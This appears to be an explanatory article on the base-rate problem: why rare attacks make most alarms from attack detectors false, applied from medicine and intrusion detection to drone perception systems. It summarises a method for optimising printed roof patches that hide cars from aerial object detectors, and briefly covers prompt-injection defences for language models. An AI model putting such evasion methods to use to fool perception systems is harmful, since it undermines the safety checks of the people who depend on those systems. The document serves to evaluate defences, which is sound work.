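# The base-rate problem in detecting rare attacks on military perception systems

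## Attack detectors, alarms and the base-rate fallacy

A perception system combines sensors, such as cameras or radars, with software that recognises objects or places in their data. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, among other things. An adversary can alter what the sensors record so that the software makes errors, and engineers can respond with an attack detector, a second program that flags sensor data that somebody has probably altered. The base-rate problem is that if attacks are rare enough, most of the detector's alarms will be false, even if it makes very few mistakes. This follows from a few lines of probability theory but runs against intuition, and psychologists were studying it decades before the first attempts to hide cars from recognition software.

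### A patch on a car roof

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used a printed pattern to hide a car from an object detector, a program that finds given kinds of objects in images (here, cars seen from above). The program computes an objectness score, which measures the detector's confidence that part of an image contains an object. Woo and Lee adjusted a digital pattern step by step to lower the highest objectness score in each image, with penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. They then printed the pattern at about 1189 by 841 millimetres, the size of a large poster, and laid it on the roof of a real car.

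For this roof patch they report an objectness score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343, which means that the object detector's confidence in the car fell to about a fifth to a third of its original level. Whether the object detector still reports the car depends on the minimum score it is set to report. The experiment also favoured the attacker by assuming full knowledge of the object detector's design and parameters. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), an earlier paper on patches that hide cars from the air, makes the same assumption and defends it for cases where the target comes from open-source code or the attacker can obtain the program and reverse-engineer it. Woo and Lee had civilian uses of aerial imagery in mind, such as environmental monitoring, but militaries have an obvious interest in hiding vehicles this way.

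A manipulated input is sensor data that an adversary has altered, physically or digitally, to make the perception system err, such as an image of the patched car. A clean input is sensor data that no adversary has altered, however unusual it looks, such as an image of a car half buried in snow or a frame washed out by the sun.

The attack detector tells the two apart. It computes a score for how manipulated an input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The object detector looks for cars, while the attack detector looks for tampering, and either can fail without the other. If the object detector misses an ordinary car in deep shade, it has made a mistake, but the attack detector should not raise an alarm because nobody has attacked anything. If the object detector finds the patched car despite the patch, the attack detector should still raise an alarm.

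### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Every check by the attack detector ends in one of four ways.

| | Manipulated input | Clean input |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No alarm** | Missed attack (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so a laboratory can measure both without knowing how common manipulated inputs are in the field.

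The base rate is the share of all checked inputs that are manipulated. It depends on the environment in which the attack detector operates, and nothing in the program determines it.

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Its calculation uses both columns of the table's top row, so it depends on how many inputs each column holds. Clinicians call it positive predictive value. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls it the Bayesian detection rate, an unfortunate name because people confuse precision with the detection rate.

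An attack detector's detection rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is an attack, while its precision is the probability that there is an attack when it raises an alarm. Developers usually quote the detection rate, but the person responding to an alarm needs to know the precision. The two can be very different, just as nearly every heavy snowfall comes with cloud but very few cloudy days bring heavy snow.

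### Bayes' theorem

The link between the two is Bayes' theorem, and one can build it up from the table. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Manipulated inputs make up a share b of everything that the attack detector checks, and a share d of those raise an alarm, so true alarms make up b × d of all checks. Clean inputs make up 1 − b, and a share f of those raise an alarm, so false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

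precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so false alarms add nearly the full false-positive rate to the total alarm rate, while true alarms add only the true-positive rate multiplied by b.

There is a second way to write the theorem that makes it easier to do in one's head. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives

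odds of an attack after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds of an attack before the alarm. The second is the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, and an alarm multiplies the odds by this ratio. The detector affects only the likelihood ratio, since the prior odds depend on how often attacks occur. An alarm is therefore more likely to be true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an attack. If one input in a thousand is manipulated, those odds are 999 to 1, so the ratio must exceed 999.

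### A test that is 99% accurate

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with the standard medical example. A test comes back positive for 99% of people who have a certain disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If you test positive, how likely are you to be ill?

With Bayes' theorem, b is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.01:

0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

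The answer is about 1%. Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of illness before the test are 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. Multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is again a probability of just under 1%.

It may help to count people. Imagine that a million take the test.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
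|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| **Negative** | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test detects 99 of the 100 ill people and correctly clears 99% of the healthy, matching its stated accuracy. But the healthy group is so large that the 1% wrongly flagged as ill far outnumber the 99 ill people the test detects.

The positive result was still useful. It raised the chance of illness from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, enough that a sensible doctor would order a further test. An alarm can likewise be very informative even if 99 in 100 such alarms are false.

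The chance that a positive result is correct depends heavily on the base rate, even when the test stays the same. A positive result from this test would be right 99% of the time if half the population had the disease, half the time if one person in a hundred had it, and about 9% of the time if one in a thousand did. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of teaching slides for clinical psychologists, Vrieze (2016) compares two clinics that use a test with a detection rate of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder in the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% do. A clinician who moved from the second clinic to the first and trusted positive results as much as before would be wrong about most of the patients the test flagged.

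### The fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how probable something is from evidence about the particular case, while giving little or no weight to how common such things are in general. In the medical example, the mistake is to conclude "I am 99% likely to be ill" from "the test is 99% accurate".

The warning goes back at least to Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They were writing for clinical psychologists, who used test scores to help decide on the diagnosis and treatment of patients. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on such tests "virtually never" gave base rates, and that this made most of the tests difficult or impossible to evaluate. Their own standard was that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rates would produce alone. That is harder to meet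 than it sounds. For the disease above, a doctor who never runs the test and tells everybody that they are healthy is right 9,999 times in 10,000, and the test is right 99 times in 100. (The comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a patient with the disease would dispute.)

Vrieze shows the same thing with published figures for one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. At one cutoff score, the scale caught every true case and wrongly flagged 32% of the other people tested. When 45% of the people tested were true cases, it classified 82% of them all correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. When 16% were true cases, it classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for guessing that nobody was a true case.

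*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. For attack detectors, the same mistake is to read the detection rate as the precision. By Bayes' theorem, the two are equal only if alarms are exactly as frequent as attacks. In the medical example, positive results are about a hundred times as frequent as the disease, so the precision is about a hundredth of the detection rate.

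Meehl and Rosen had made an observation about a profession. According to a later literature review, the first controlled laboratory study was in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). In one of its experiments, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's, however informative the sketch, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels. If the first group put a man at 50%, the second should have put him at about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

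The subjects understood the proportions. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But the subjects ignored the base rate when given an uninformative description. One sketch described Dick, a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, and included nothing relevant to his profession. The median answer in both groups was 50%.

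*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) is a review written for the American defence research agency DARPA, which was interested in the subject because military decisions rely heavily on intuitive judgement. Its main example is a witness who says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, and the base rate of green cabs in the city is 15%, with the rest blue. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the cab was green is 41%. Most subjects ignored the base rate. The typical answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about a tenth of subjects came close to 41%. Bar-Hillel tested several explanations and concluded that people ignore base rates because base rates seem irrelevant to them. She also cites an experiment in which the psychologist Hammerton left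 the base rate out of a similar problem, making it impossible to solve, and his subjects did not notice that anything was missing.

Most of these experiments gave hypothetical puzzles to students and volunteers, and later findings were less uniform. Some researchers found that people do make some use of base rates when the experimenter supplies them. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* partly avoided this difficulty by letting subjects supply their own base rates in a task where they were trying to be accurate, and they still confused the two probabilities. Base-rate neglect seems to be a strong tendency that the wording of a problem can weaken. Bar-Hillel adds that it affects even trained statisticians when they rely on intuition rather than calculation.

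### The arithmetic without the error

Training can teach people to avoid the base-rate fallacy, but it does not change the alarms they receive. Even if the doctor and all million patients know Bayes' theorem, the test still returns 10,098 positive results, of which 9,999 are false. Likewise, suppose an attack detector had the same rates and one input in 10,000 was manipulated. An operator who correctly read every alarm as a 1% chance of an attack would still face about a hundred false alarms for each true one. The alarms would change only if the false-positive rate, the detection rate or the base rate changed.

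The distinction is easy to lose because writers use "base-rate fallacy" for both things. Bar-Hillel uses it for an error in people's judgement. Axelsson, who brought the idea from medicine and psychology to computer security, also uses it for the arithmetic itself, in which a rare event requires a very low false-positive rate before most alarms can be true. It is clearer to keep "fallacy" for the error and call the arithmetic the base-rate problem. People can also make the opposite error. An operator who has learned that nearly all alarms are false may conclude that they carry no information, when an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 multiplies the odds of an attack by 99.

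## The argument first made for computer intrusions

An intrusion detection system is a program that watches activity on a computer or network and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Researchers had been working on such programs for about twenty years when Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that they had underestimated the problem of false alarms. He thought avoiding false alarms was a bigger obstacle than recognising attacks. He applied the theorem used in the medical example to assumptions about a workplace and calculated the false-positive rate that a detector must reach. In 2000 he expanded the paper with a comparison against real detectors.

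### A day at a small installation

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The computers log what users and programs do, and each log entry is called an audit record. He assumed that the site produces 1,000,000 audit records and has two attempted intrusions a day. From an earlier study of the traces intruders leave in logs, he estimated that an average intrusion affects ten records. That makes 20 records out of 1,000,000, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

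Finally, he assumed that the site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if about half of them are false.

Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, so the detector checks 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision for any detector.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
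|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | about 2% |

The detector in the last row catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of only 1 in 1,000, but 100 of its 102 daily alarms are false. Axelsson expected that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when the alarm went off. He worried even about the second row, where the officer gets two or three alarms a day and could easily investigate them all, because an officer who finds nothing nearly half the time may stop looking.

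Axelsson also calculated that the officer can trust the absence of an alarm almost completely, however bad the detector is, because 99,998 of every 100,000 events are innocent. This is little evidence that the detector works, since a detector that was switched off would do just as well by this measure.

### Why false alarms set the limit

At Axelsson's site the odds against an intrusion are 49,999 to 1, so most alarms can be true only if the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, exceeds 49,999. Because the detection rate cannot exceed 1, the false-positive rate must be below about 1 in 50,000, even for a detector that catches every intrusion.

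The two rates also leave very different room for improvement. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 1.4, and then there is nothing left to gain. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies them by 100. A detector that catches only one intrusion in ten, but has a false-positive rate of one in a million, has the same precision as the perfect detector in the table's first row. (It would be a poor guard, of course. High precision only means that its rare alarms deserve belief.)

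Lowering a detector's threshold catches more intrusions but usually flags more innocent events too. Suppose that a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 70% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Precision then falls from 58% to 38%, even though both false-positive rates look negligible. Axelsson advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of innocent events that could have set off an alarm.

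Axelsson made up the base rate, but his conclusion holds even if that rate is quite far off. If the site suffered twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of only 17%. It would reach 50% at a hundred intrusions a day. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly.

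### Real detectors against the requirement

Axelsson decided that his imaginary site needed a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In the 1999 paper, he doubted that any kind of detector could perform that well. In the 2000 version, he compared these rates with the results of three studies, using the best figure wherever a study gave a range.

The studies covered different kinds of detector. A signature detector looks for known hostile patterns, so it has trouble with new attacks. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags whatever is unusual, so it can detect new attacks but also flags harmless activity that is new.

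Both anomaly detectors in Helman and Liepins (1993) had false-positive rates at least ten times what the requirement allowed. Warrender and colleagues (1999) tested programs that learn the usual sequences of requests that software makes to the operating system. Most of their data came from computers in ordinary use, and two of their methods came close to the requirement. Lincoln Laboratory tested signature detectors for DARPA on simulated traffic modelled partly on a US Air Force base. The best of these detectors also came close, but two others had false-positive rates at least ten times as high as the best detector's.

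Several of the systems exceeded the limit by a factor of ten to a thousand. At his imaginary site, between about one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been true.

Axelsson was suspicious of the good results in the DARPA study because detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms did not increase. He conjectured that the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic, so that nothing in the test could trigger new kinds of false alarm. He could not check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

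He acknowledged that he had assumed a great deal. He called his base rate subjective and wanted later researchers to measure it or derive it from a model of how intruders behave. He assumed ten records per intrusion for convenience, but some intrusions take far more data to recognise. Someone using a stolen account, for instance, may leave traces in many more records. He also treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Since nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Better information on any of these points could raise or lower the requirement of 1 in 100,000. He ended the 2000 paper by saying that it would take as much further work to prove that detectors could not meet such a standard as to prove that they could.

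### Analysts for a whole network

Erbacher (2022), at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, returned to the problem in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He thought his field had forgotten Axelsson's paper and no longer understood what a "low" false-positive rate meant, so he calculated how many people it would take to handle the false alarms on a large network.

He began with a university campus that received 2.5 terabytes of data from the internet each day in 2011. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and he assumed the detector checks every packet separately.

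| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Incoming data per hour | 104 billion bytes |
| Packets per hour, at about 871 bytes each | 119.6 million |
| False alarms per hour, if 0.37% of packets raise one | about 443,000 |
| Analysts per shift, at 12 alarms an hour each | about 37,000 |
| Analysts in total, for four shifts | about 148,000 |

This is the staff for a single detector. Erbacher cites an exercise in which 11 people used 75 different security tools between them. For comparison, he cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

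The 0.37% is less reliable than the rest because it comes from a 2018 paper whose results table gives different values for the "false alarm rate" and the false-positive rate, even though the paper's formula for the first is the usual formula for the second. Erbacher had to guess what the authors meant. He argues that only the order of magnitude matters, and the figure is close to the 0.31% that Lee and Stolfo reported for a detector in 1998.

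Unlike Axelsson's calculation, Erbacher's does not use a base rate. The 37,000 analysts would be just as busy if nobody ever attacked the campus. Erbacher calculated how much labour false alarms require, not how likely an alarm is to be true. A small site may have only three alarms a week but very low precision, while a network under constant attack may have excellent precision and still produce more alarms than its analysts can handle.

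The calculation depends most on the assumption that somebody reviews every alarm separately. Twelve alarms an hour allows five minutes for each, so an analyst would spend five minutes on one packet of a download, then another five on the next packet of the same download. A sensible organisation would group the alarms by connection and review each connection once.

How much work this saves depends on how the false alarms are distributed among connections. Suppose every connection consists of 100 packets, which gives the campus about 1.2 million connections an hour. If the detector flags either all the packets in an innocent connection or none of them, the 443,000 false alarms belong to about 4,400 connections, and 369 analysts per shift can review them. If false alarms occur independently in each packet, about 31% of connections will contain at least one, and analysts will have about 371,000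 connections to review, not many fewer than the original number of alarms. The real number is probably closer to the first case, since whatever makes a detector misjudge one packet of a download is likely to affect the next, but someone would have to measure it.

Erbacher knew about this objection. He grants that the problem is less severe for detectors that examine whole sessions, and he suggests discarding packets from verified connections before the check and removing duplicate alarms after it. But he complains that researchers have never validated their claim that analysts can quickly skip most false alarms. The survey he cites found that 64% of alerts were redundant. If the same were true of his packet alarms, removing the duplicates would still leave work for about 13,000 analysts per shift. However, the 64% figure comes from alerts at companies, and packet alarms may well be redundant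 much more often.

The figure of 37,000 analysts per shift is best read as an estimate for the most naive use of a packet detector. Grouping might reduce it a hundredfold, but a few hundred analysts per shift would still be far too many for one tool at one university.

### Five meanings of "false alarm rate"

Repeating these calculations for another detector requires its false-positive rate, which Erbacher found is often hard to determine from published papers. Authors use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. The table applies their formulas to one day at Axelsson's site, when a detector catches one of the two intrusions and raises 100 false alarms.

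| Formula for the "false alarm rate" | Result for the same day |
|---|---|
| False alarms divided by all innocent events | 0.1% |
| False alarms divided by all alarms | 99% |
| Missed intrusions divided by all intrusions | 50% |
| Average of the first and third formulas | 25% |
| Sum of the first and third formulas | 50.1% |

The first formula is the false-positive rate, and the second is one minus the precision. Erbacher rejects the other three because a missed intrusion is by definition not an alarm. He suspects some of them began as typing errors that later authors copied. He also found a paper that used the term without defining it.

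"Detection rate" is also used inconsistently. Most authors mean the share of attacks that raise an alarm, but Erbacher found one paper that used the formula for precision and another that used the share of innocent traffic correctly passed. A survey of the field then compared the detection rates from such papers as if they measured the same thing. He proposes abandoning both terms and publishing the formula for every reported measure, together with the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

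Even Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He defines it as the false-positive rate, but elsewhere in the same paper he calls a false alarm rate of 50% intolerable, meaning that half the alarms are false. At his site, a false-positive rate of 50% would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day.

Erbacher took many of his examples from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search for "intrusion detection techniques". These examples show that the confusion occurs in papers that people are likely to read and cite, but they don't show what share of all papers contain it.

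### Whether researchers took the lesson

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson extended the earlier criticism to machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to recognise attacks. One difficulty they identified was a "semantic gap" in anomaly detection. A program can learn that some traffic is unusual, but the security officer needs to know whether it is hostile, and much unusual traffic is not. Real traffic is also so varied that a threshold chosen in the laboratory may give quite different error rates on a live network.

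*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often researchers make such mistakes. It lists ten and checks for them in 30 papers published over about a decade at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped settle disagreements, and they resolved any doubt in the paper's favor. One of the ten is the base-rate fallacy, defined as ignoring a large imbalance between attacks and innocent events when interpreting a detector's results.

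The review found the fallacy in three of the 30 papers (10%). It also reports that, with partial cases included, every mistake on its list affected at least 17% of the papers, so the fallacy must have affected at least five.

That is fewer than one might expect after Axelsson and Erbacher, but the definition covers only authors who draw the wrong conclusion from their results. An author can avoid the fallacy by not discussing what the false-positive rate would mean in use, but this leaves the reader uninformed. Arp and colleagues have a separate entry for authors who report measures that hide the base-rate problem, such as accuracy alone, and they found this at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

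Arp and colleagues surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers, and 49 of 135 replied. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and only 46% thought it easy to avoid. The survey is weak evidence of how common the fallacy is, because most of the researchers didn't reply and nearly all who did had just read a paper about these mistakes. But it suggests that experts in the field did not regard the problem as solved.

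One experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how a test can make detection look too easy. They compared two detectors on a recording of network traffic in which malicious software called Mirai spreads between devices. One was Kitsune, which combines many neural networks, and the other was a simple rule that flags any ten-second window with an unusual number of packets. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the attack traffic and the simple rule detected 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous in the recording that counting packets was enough to find it. Arp and colleagues point out that a real attack would probably be a tiny proportion of the traffic.

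They recommend that authors report precision and discuss false alarms in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work the detector would create. But they warn that precision is also misleading when attacks are far more common in the test data than in the real world. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on their paper, Biggio agrees that when attacks are very rare, even an extremely low false-positive rate is typically unacceptable in many security applications.

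More recent work gives little sign that the problem has gone away. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, still lists base-rate neglect among the pitfalls to check for. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) warn that unrealistically high attack rates in test data inflate detectors' results, and that reviewers who only rerun an author's code often miss such flaws. They built a tool to detect these flaws automatically but tested it on the same 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had marked. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of security research that uses large language models, found at least one methodological pitfall in every paper it examined, and the papers' authors had discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls. The most common were specific to language models, such as cutting off inputs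 that are too long, so the study does not show whether the base-rate fallacy has become rarer.

The most direct evidence on how false-positive rates are reported comes from *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which compares six published defences against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in the material that a language model reads. Only three of the six systems came with a usable false-positive rate, and each rate depended on a different condition, such as the choice of threshold or underlying model. Two came with no false-positive rate at all. One of those two, MCP-Guard, includes a detector with 96.01% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and innocent inputs. Its false-positive rate on that set could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. If the errors were evenly split between attacks and innocent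 inputs, and one input in a thousand were an attack, about 2% of the detector's alarms would be true.

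## The argument applied to a military sensor

Axelsson and Erbacher wrote about computer networks, but Bayes' theorem works the same way for a camera on a drone.

### A thousand hours of drone video

In a hypothetical example, surveillance drones fly 1,000 hours over a contested area, and an attack detector checks one video frame a second, or 3.6 million frames in total. The enemy has put printed patches on the roofs of some vehicles, as Woo and Lee did with their car. The drones see a patched vehicle ten times, for ten seconds each time. That gives 100 manipulated frames, a base rate of 1 in 36,000. The ten sightings are an assumption, though the resulting base rate happens to be close to the one Axelsson assumed for his computers.

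Suppose the attack detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 manipulated frames and on about 36,000 of the 3,599,900 clean ones. Its precision is 95 / 36,094, or 0.26%, so about one alarm in 380 is true. (On a test set with equal numbers of manipulated and clean frames, 99% of its alarms would be true.)

The operators get 36 false alarms per hour of flight, or one every 100 seconds. They come across a patched vehicle once in 100 hours, so they get about 3,600 false alarms for every patched vehicle. At Erbacher's figure of 12 alarms per analyst per hour, each drone in the air would need three people to review its alarms. His figure, which allows five minutes per alarm, is for network alerts. Checking a video frame may take much less time, but deciding whether a roof carries a patch or a tarpaulin could take longer.

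A war can produce much more than a thousand hours of video. Coalition aircraft collected more than 3,000 hours in the initial weeks of the invasion of Iraq, according to the U.S. Air Force's history page *2003*. The same attack detector would have raised about 108,000 false alarms on that footage.

A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 1,000 hours | False alarms per flight hour | Precision |
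|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36,000 | 36 | 0.26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 360 | 0.36 | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36 | 0.036 | 73% |

The detector would have to produce only 95 false alarms among the 3,599,900 clean frames for half its alarms to be true. That is a false-positive rate of 2.64 in 100,000, about 380 times lower than the rate in the example. At its current rate, catching all 100 manipulated frames instead of 95 would only raise its precision from 0.26% to 0.28%.

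The guess of ten encounters could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. With a false-positive rate of 1%, half the alarms would be true only if patched vehicles were in view for more than ten of the 1,000 hours, which would take 3,750 encounters.

The 1% false-positive rate assumed here is also stricter than some published targets. Developers commonly set the threshold by running the attack detector on clean data and picking a score that only a chosen share of the inputs exceeds. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early paper on detecting manipulated images, aimed for a false-positive rate below 5%, on the grounds that most real inputs are benign and a detector with a high false-positive rate would be useless for many security tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text,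 gives 2% as an example of a target. In the drone example, about one alarm in 760 would be true at a 2% false-positive rate, and about one in 1,900 at 5%.

The 95% detection rate may be too high. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on making aerial object detectors harder to fool, studies roof patches on cars but excludes cars and patches that are partly hidden. A drone over woods or a town would often encounter both, and a partly hidden patch may be harder for an attack detector to spot, though it may also do less to hide the car.

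### How often to check

Checking one frame a second was arbitrary, and the rate affects the workload but not the precision. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) timed three programs that check single images, which took between 0.018 and 0.049 seconds per image. The fastest could keep up with a camera that records 55 frames a second. If the drone's attack detector checked 55 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 1,980 false alarms per flight hour instead of 36. Its precision would still be 0.26%, because the patched vehicles would also appear in 55 times as many frames.

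*DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, suggests checking only some of a video's frames, partly to reduce false alerts. This reduces the work, but it does not change the odds that any given alarm is true, and it can miss an attack altogether. A drone that checked one frame every 20 seconds would check no frames during half of its ten-second encounters.

### The unit of decision

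So far, the unit of decision, meaning what a single alarm decision covers, has been one frame. It could instead be a tracked object or a whole flight. Axelsson called this choice the "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had somewhat skirted it by grouping his audit records in tens. The grouping did not affect his base rate, because it reduced the number of intrusive units and the total by the same factor. He thought a more detailed study would use different units for different detectors and kinds of intrusion.

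The choice of unit makes a large difference for the drones. Suppose their tracker, the software that links detections of the same object across successive frames, follows 20,000 objects in the 1,000 flight hours, and ten of these are manipulated. If the attack detector makes one decision per object, the base rate is now 1 in 2,000. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% per object, the detector raises on average 9.5 true alarms and about 200 false ones. Precision is about 4.5%, and operators get one false alarm every five flight hours.

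The base rate is 18 times higher than before because the drones spend most of their time filming empty ground or watching the same harmless vehicles for minutes at a time. This footage adds clean frames but few clean objects.

Another reason to decide by object is that trackers tolerate brief failures of the object detector. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that a tracker deletes an object only after losing it for a set number of frames, and argues that only attacks that last longer than this should count. A manipulation that spoils one frame and leaves the track intact may not be worth an alarm.

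A larger unit can also dilute the evidence of an attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which the attacker falsifies the position of one object. An existing defence's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494 on average under attack, because changing one object hardly affected it. The paper proposes scoring the most safety-critical objects separately. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of clean cases, which implies that about one clean object in twenty raises an alarm.

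Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard, an attack detector that checks whether a tracked object moves the way its label would suggest. If the perception system labels something a person and it moves like a car, somebody may have tampered with the input. In real-world experiments with displayed and projected patches, PercepGuard detected 96% of the attacks on average. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow a target by camera, cites a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate for PercepGuard. If PercepGuard had the same rates on the 20,000 objects in the example, it would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 1%.

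Counting by object leaves out any vehicle that a patch hides completely. If the object detector never reports the car, the tracker has nothing to follow, and there is no decision about the car to count. The ten manipulated objects in the example must therefore be ones that the patch disguises as something else or hides only some of the time. An attack detector for completely hidden vehicles would have to examine frames, or regions within them.

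### Why rates per frame do not carry over

The recount assumed rates of 95% and 1% per object. A test on single frames would not establish these rates, even for the same program, because they depend on how the program combines its results from several frames and, as with the packets of a network connection, on whether its errors tend to occur together.

Consider a clean truck that stays in view for ten frames, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

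| Rule for raising an alarm on the object | Chance of a false alarm if errors in different frames are independent | Chance if the program errs in all ten frames or none |
|---|---|---|
| At least one frame looks manipulated | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least six frames look manipulated | about 2 in 10 billion | 1% |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent checks goes wrong. Under the same rule, a truck in view for three minutes would raise a false alarm 84% of the time. The six-frame rule almost eliminates false alarms if errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the truck carries a striped tarpaulin that looks like a patch in every frame. The false-alarm rates in these two extremes differ by a factor of almost 50 million, and only a test on tracked objects can show where a particular detector falls between them.

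Checking several frames can also change the detection rate. If a program has an independent 5% chance of missing each manipulated frame, it will almost certainly flag at least one of ten such frames. But if the program misses 5% of patches in every frame they appear in, checking more frames will not help it detect those patches.

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* reports that pooling frames improved accuracy for some objects and reduced it for another. As one detector pooled more images, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 93.8% for clean stop signs and from 95.8% to 99.6% for yield signs, but fell from 48.2% to 40.4% for clean 35 mph speed limit signs. A majority vote would produce this pattern because it strengthens whichever answer is more common. It helps when most single-frame answers are right and hurts when most are wrong.

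Counting by flight, a still larger unit, shows how misleading a rate borrowed from another unit can be. If the 1,000 hours consist of 100 flights and each encounter falls on a different flight, one flight in ten is manipulated. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate per flight would then have a precision of 91%. But each ten-hour flight contains 36,000 frames, so a detector that flags 1% of clean frames would raise about 360 false alarms per flight. A false-positive rate of 1% per flight allows only one false alarm in 1,000 hours of clean flying, which is much harder to achieve than 1% per frame. Even after a true alarm, operators would know only that something was wrong in the last ten hours.

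### What must hold for the argument to transfer

Axelsson's conclusion rested on features of his imaginary office that a military sensor may or may not share. The argument has four premises:

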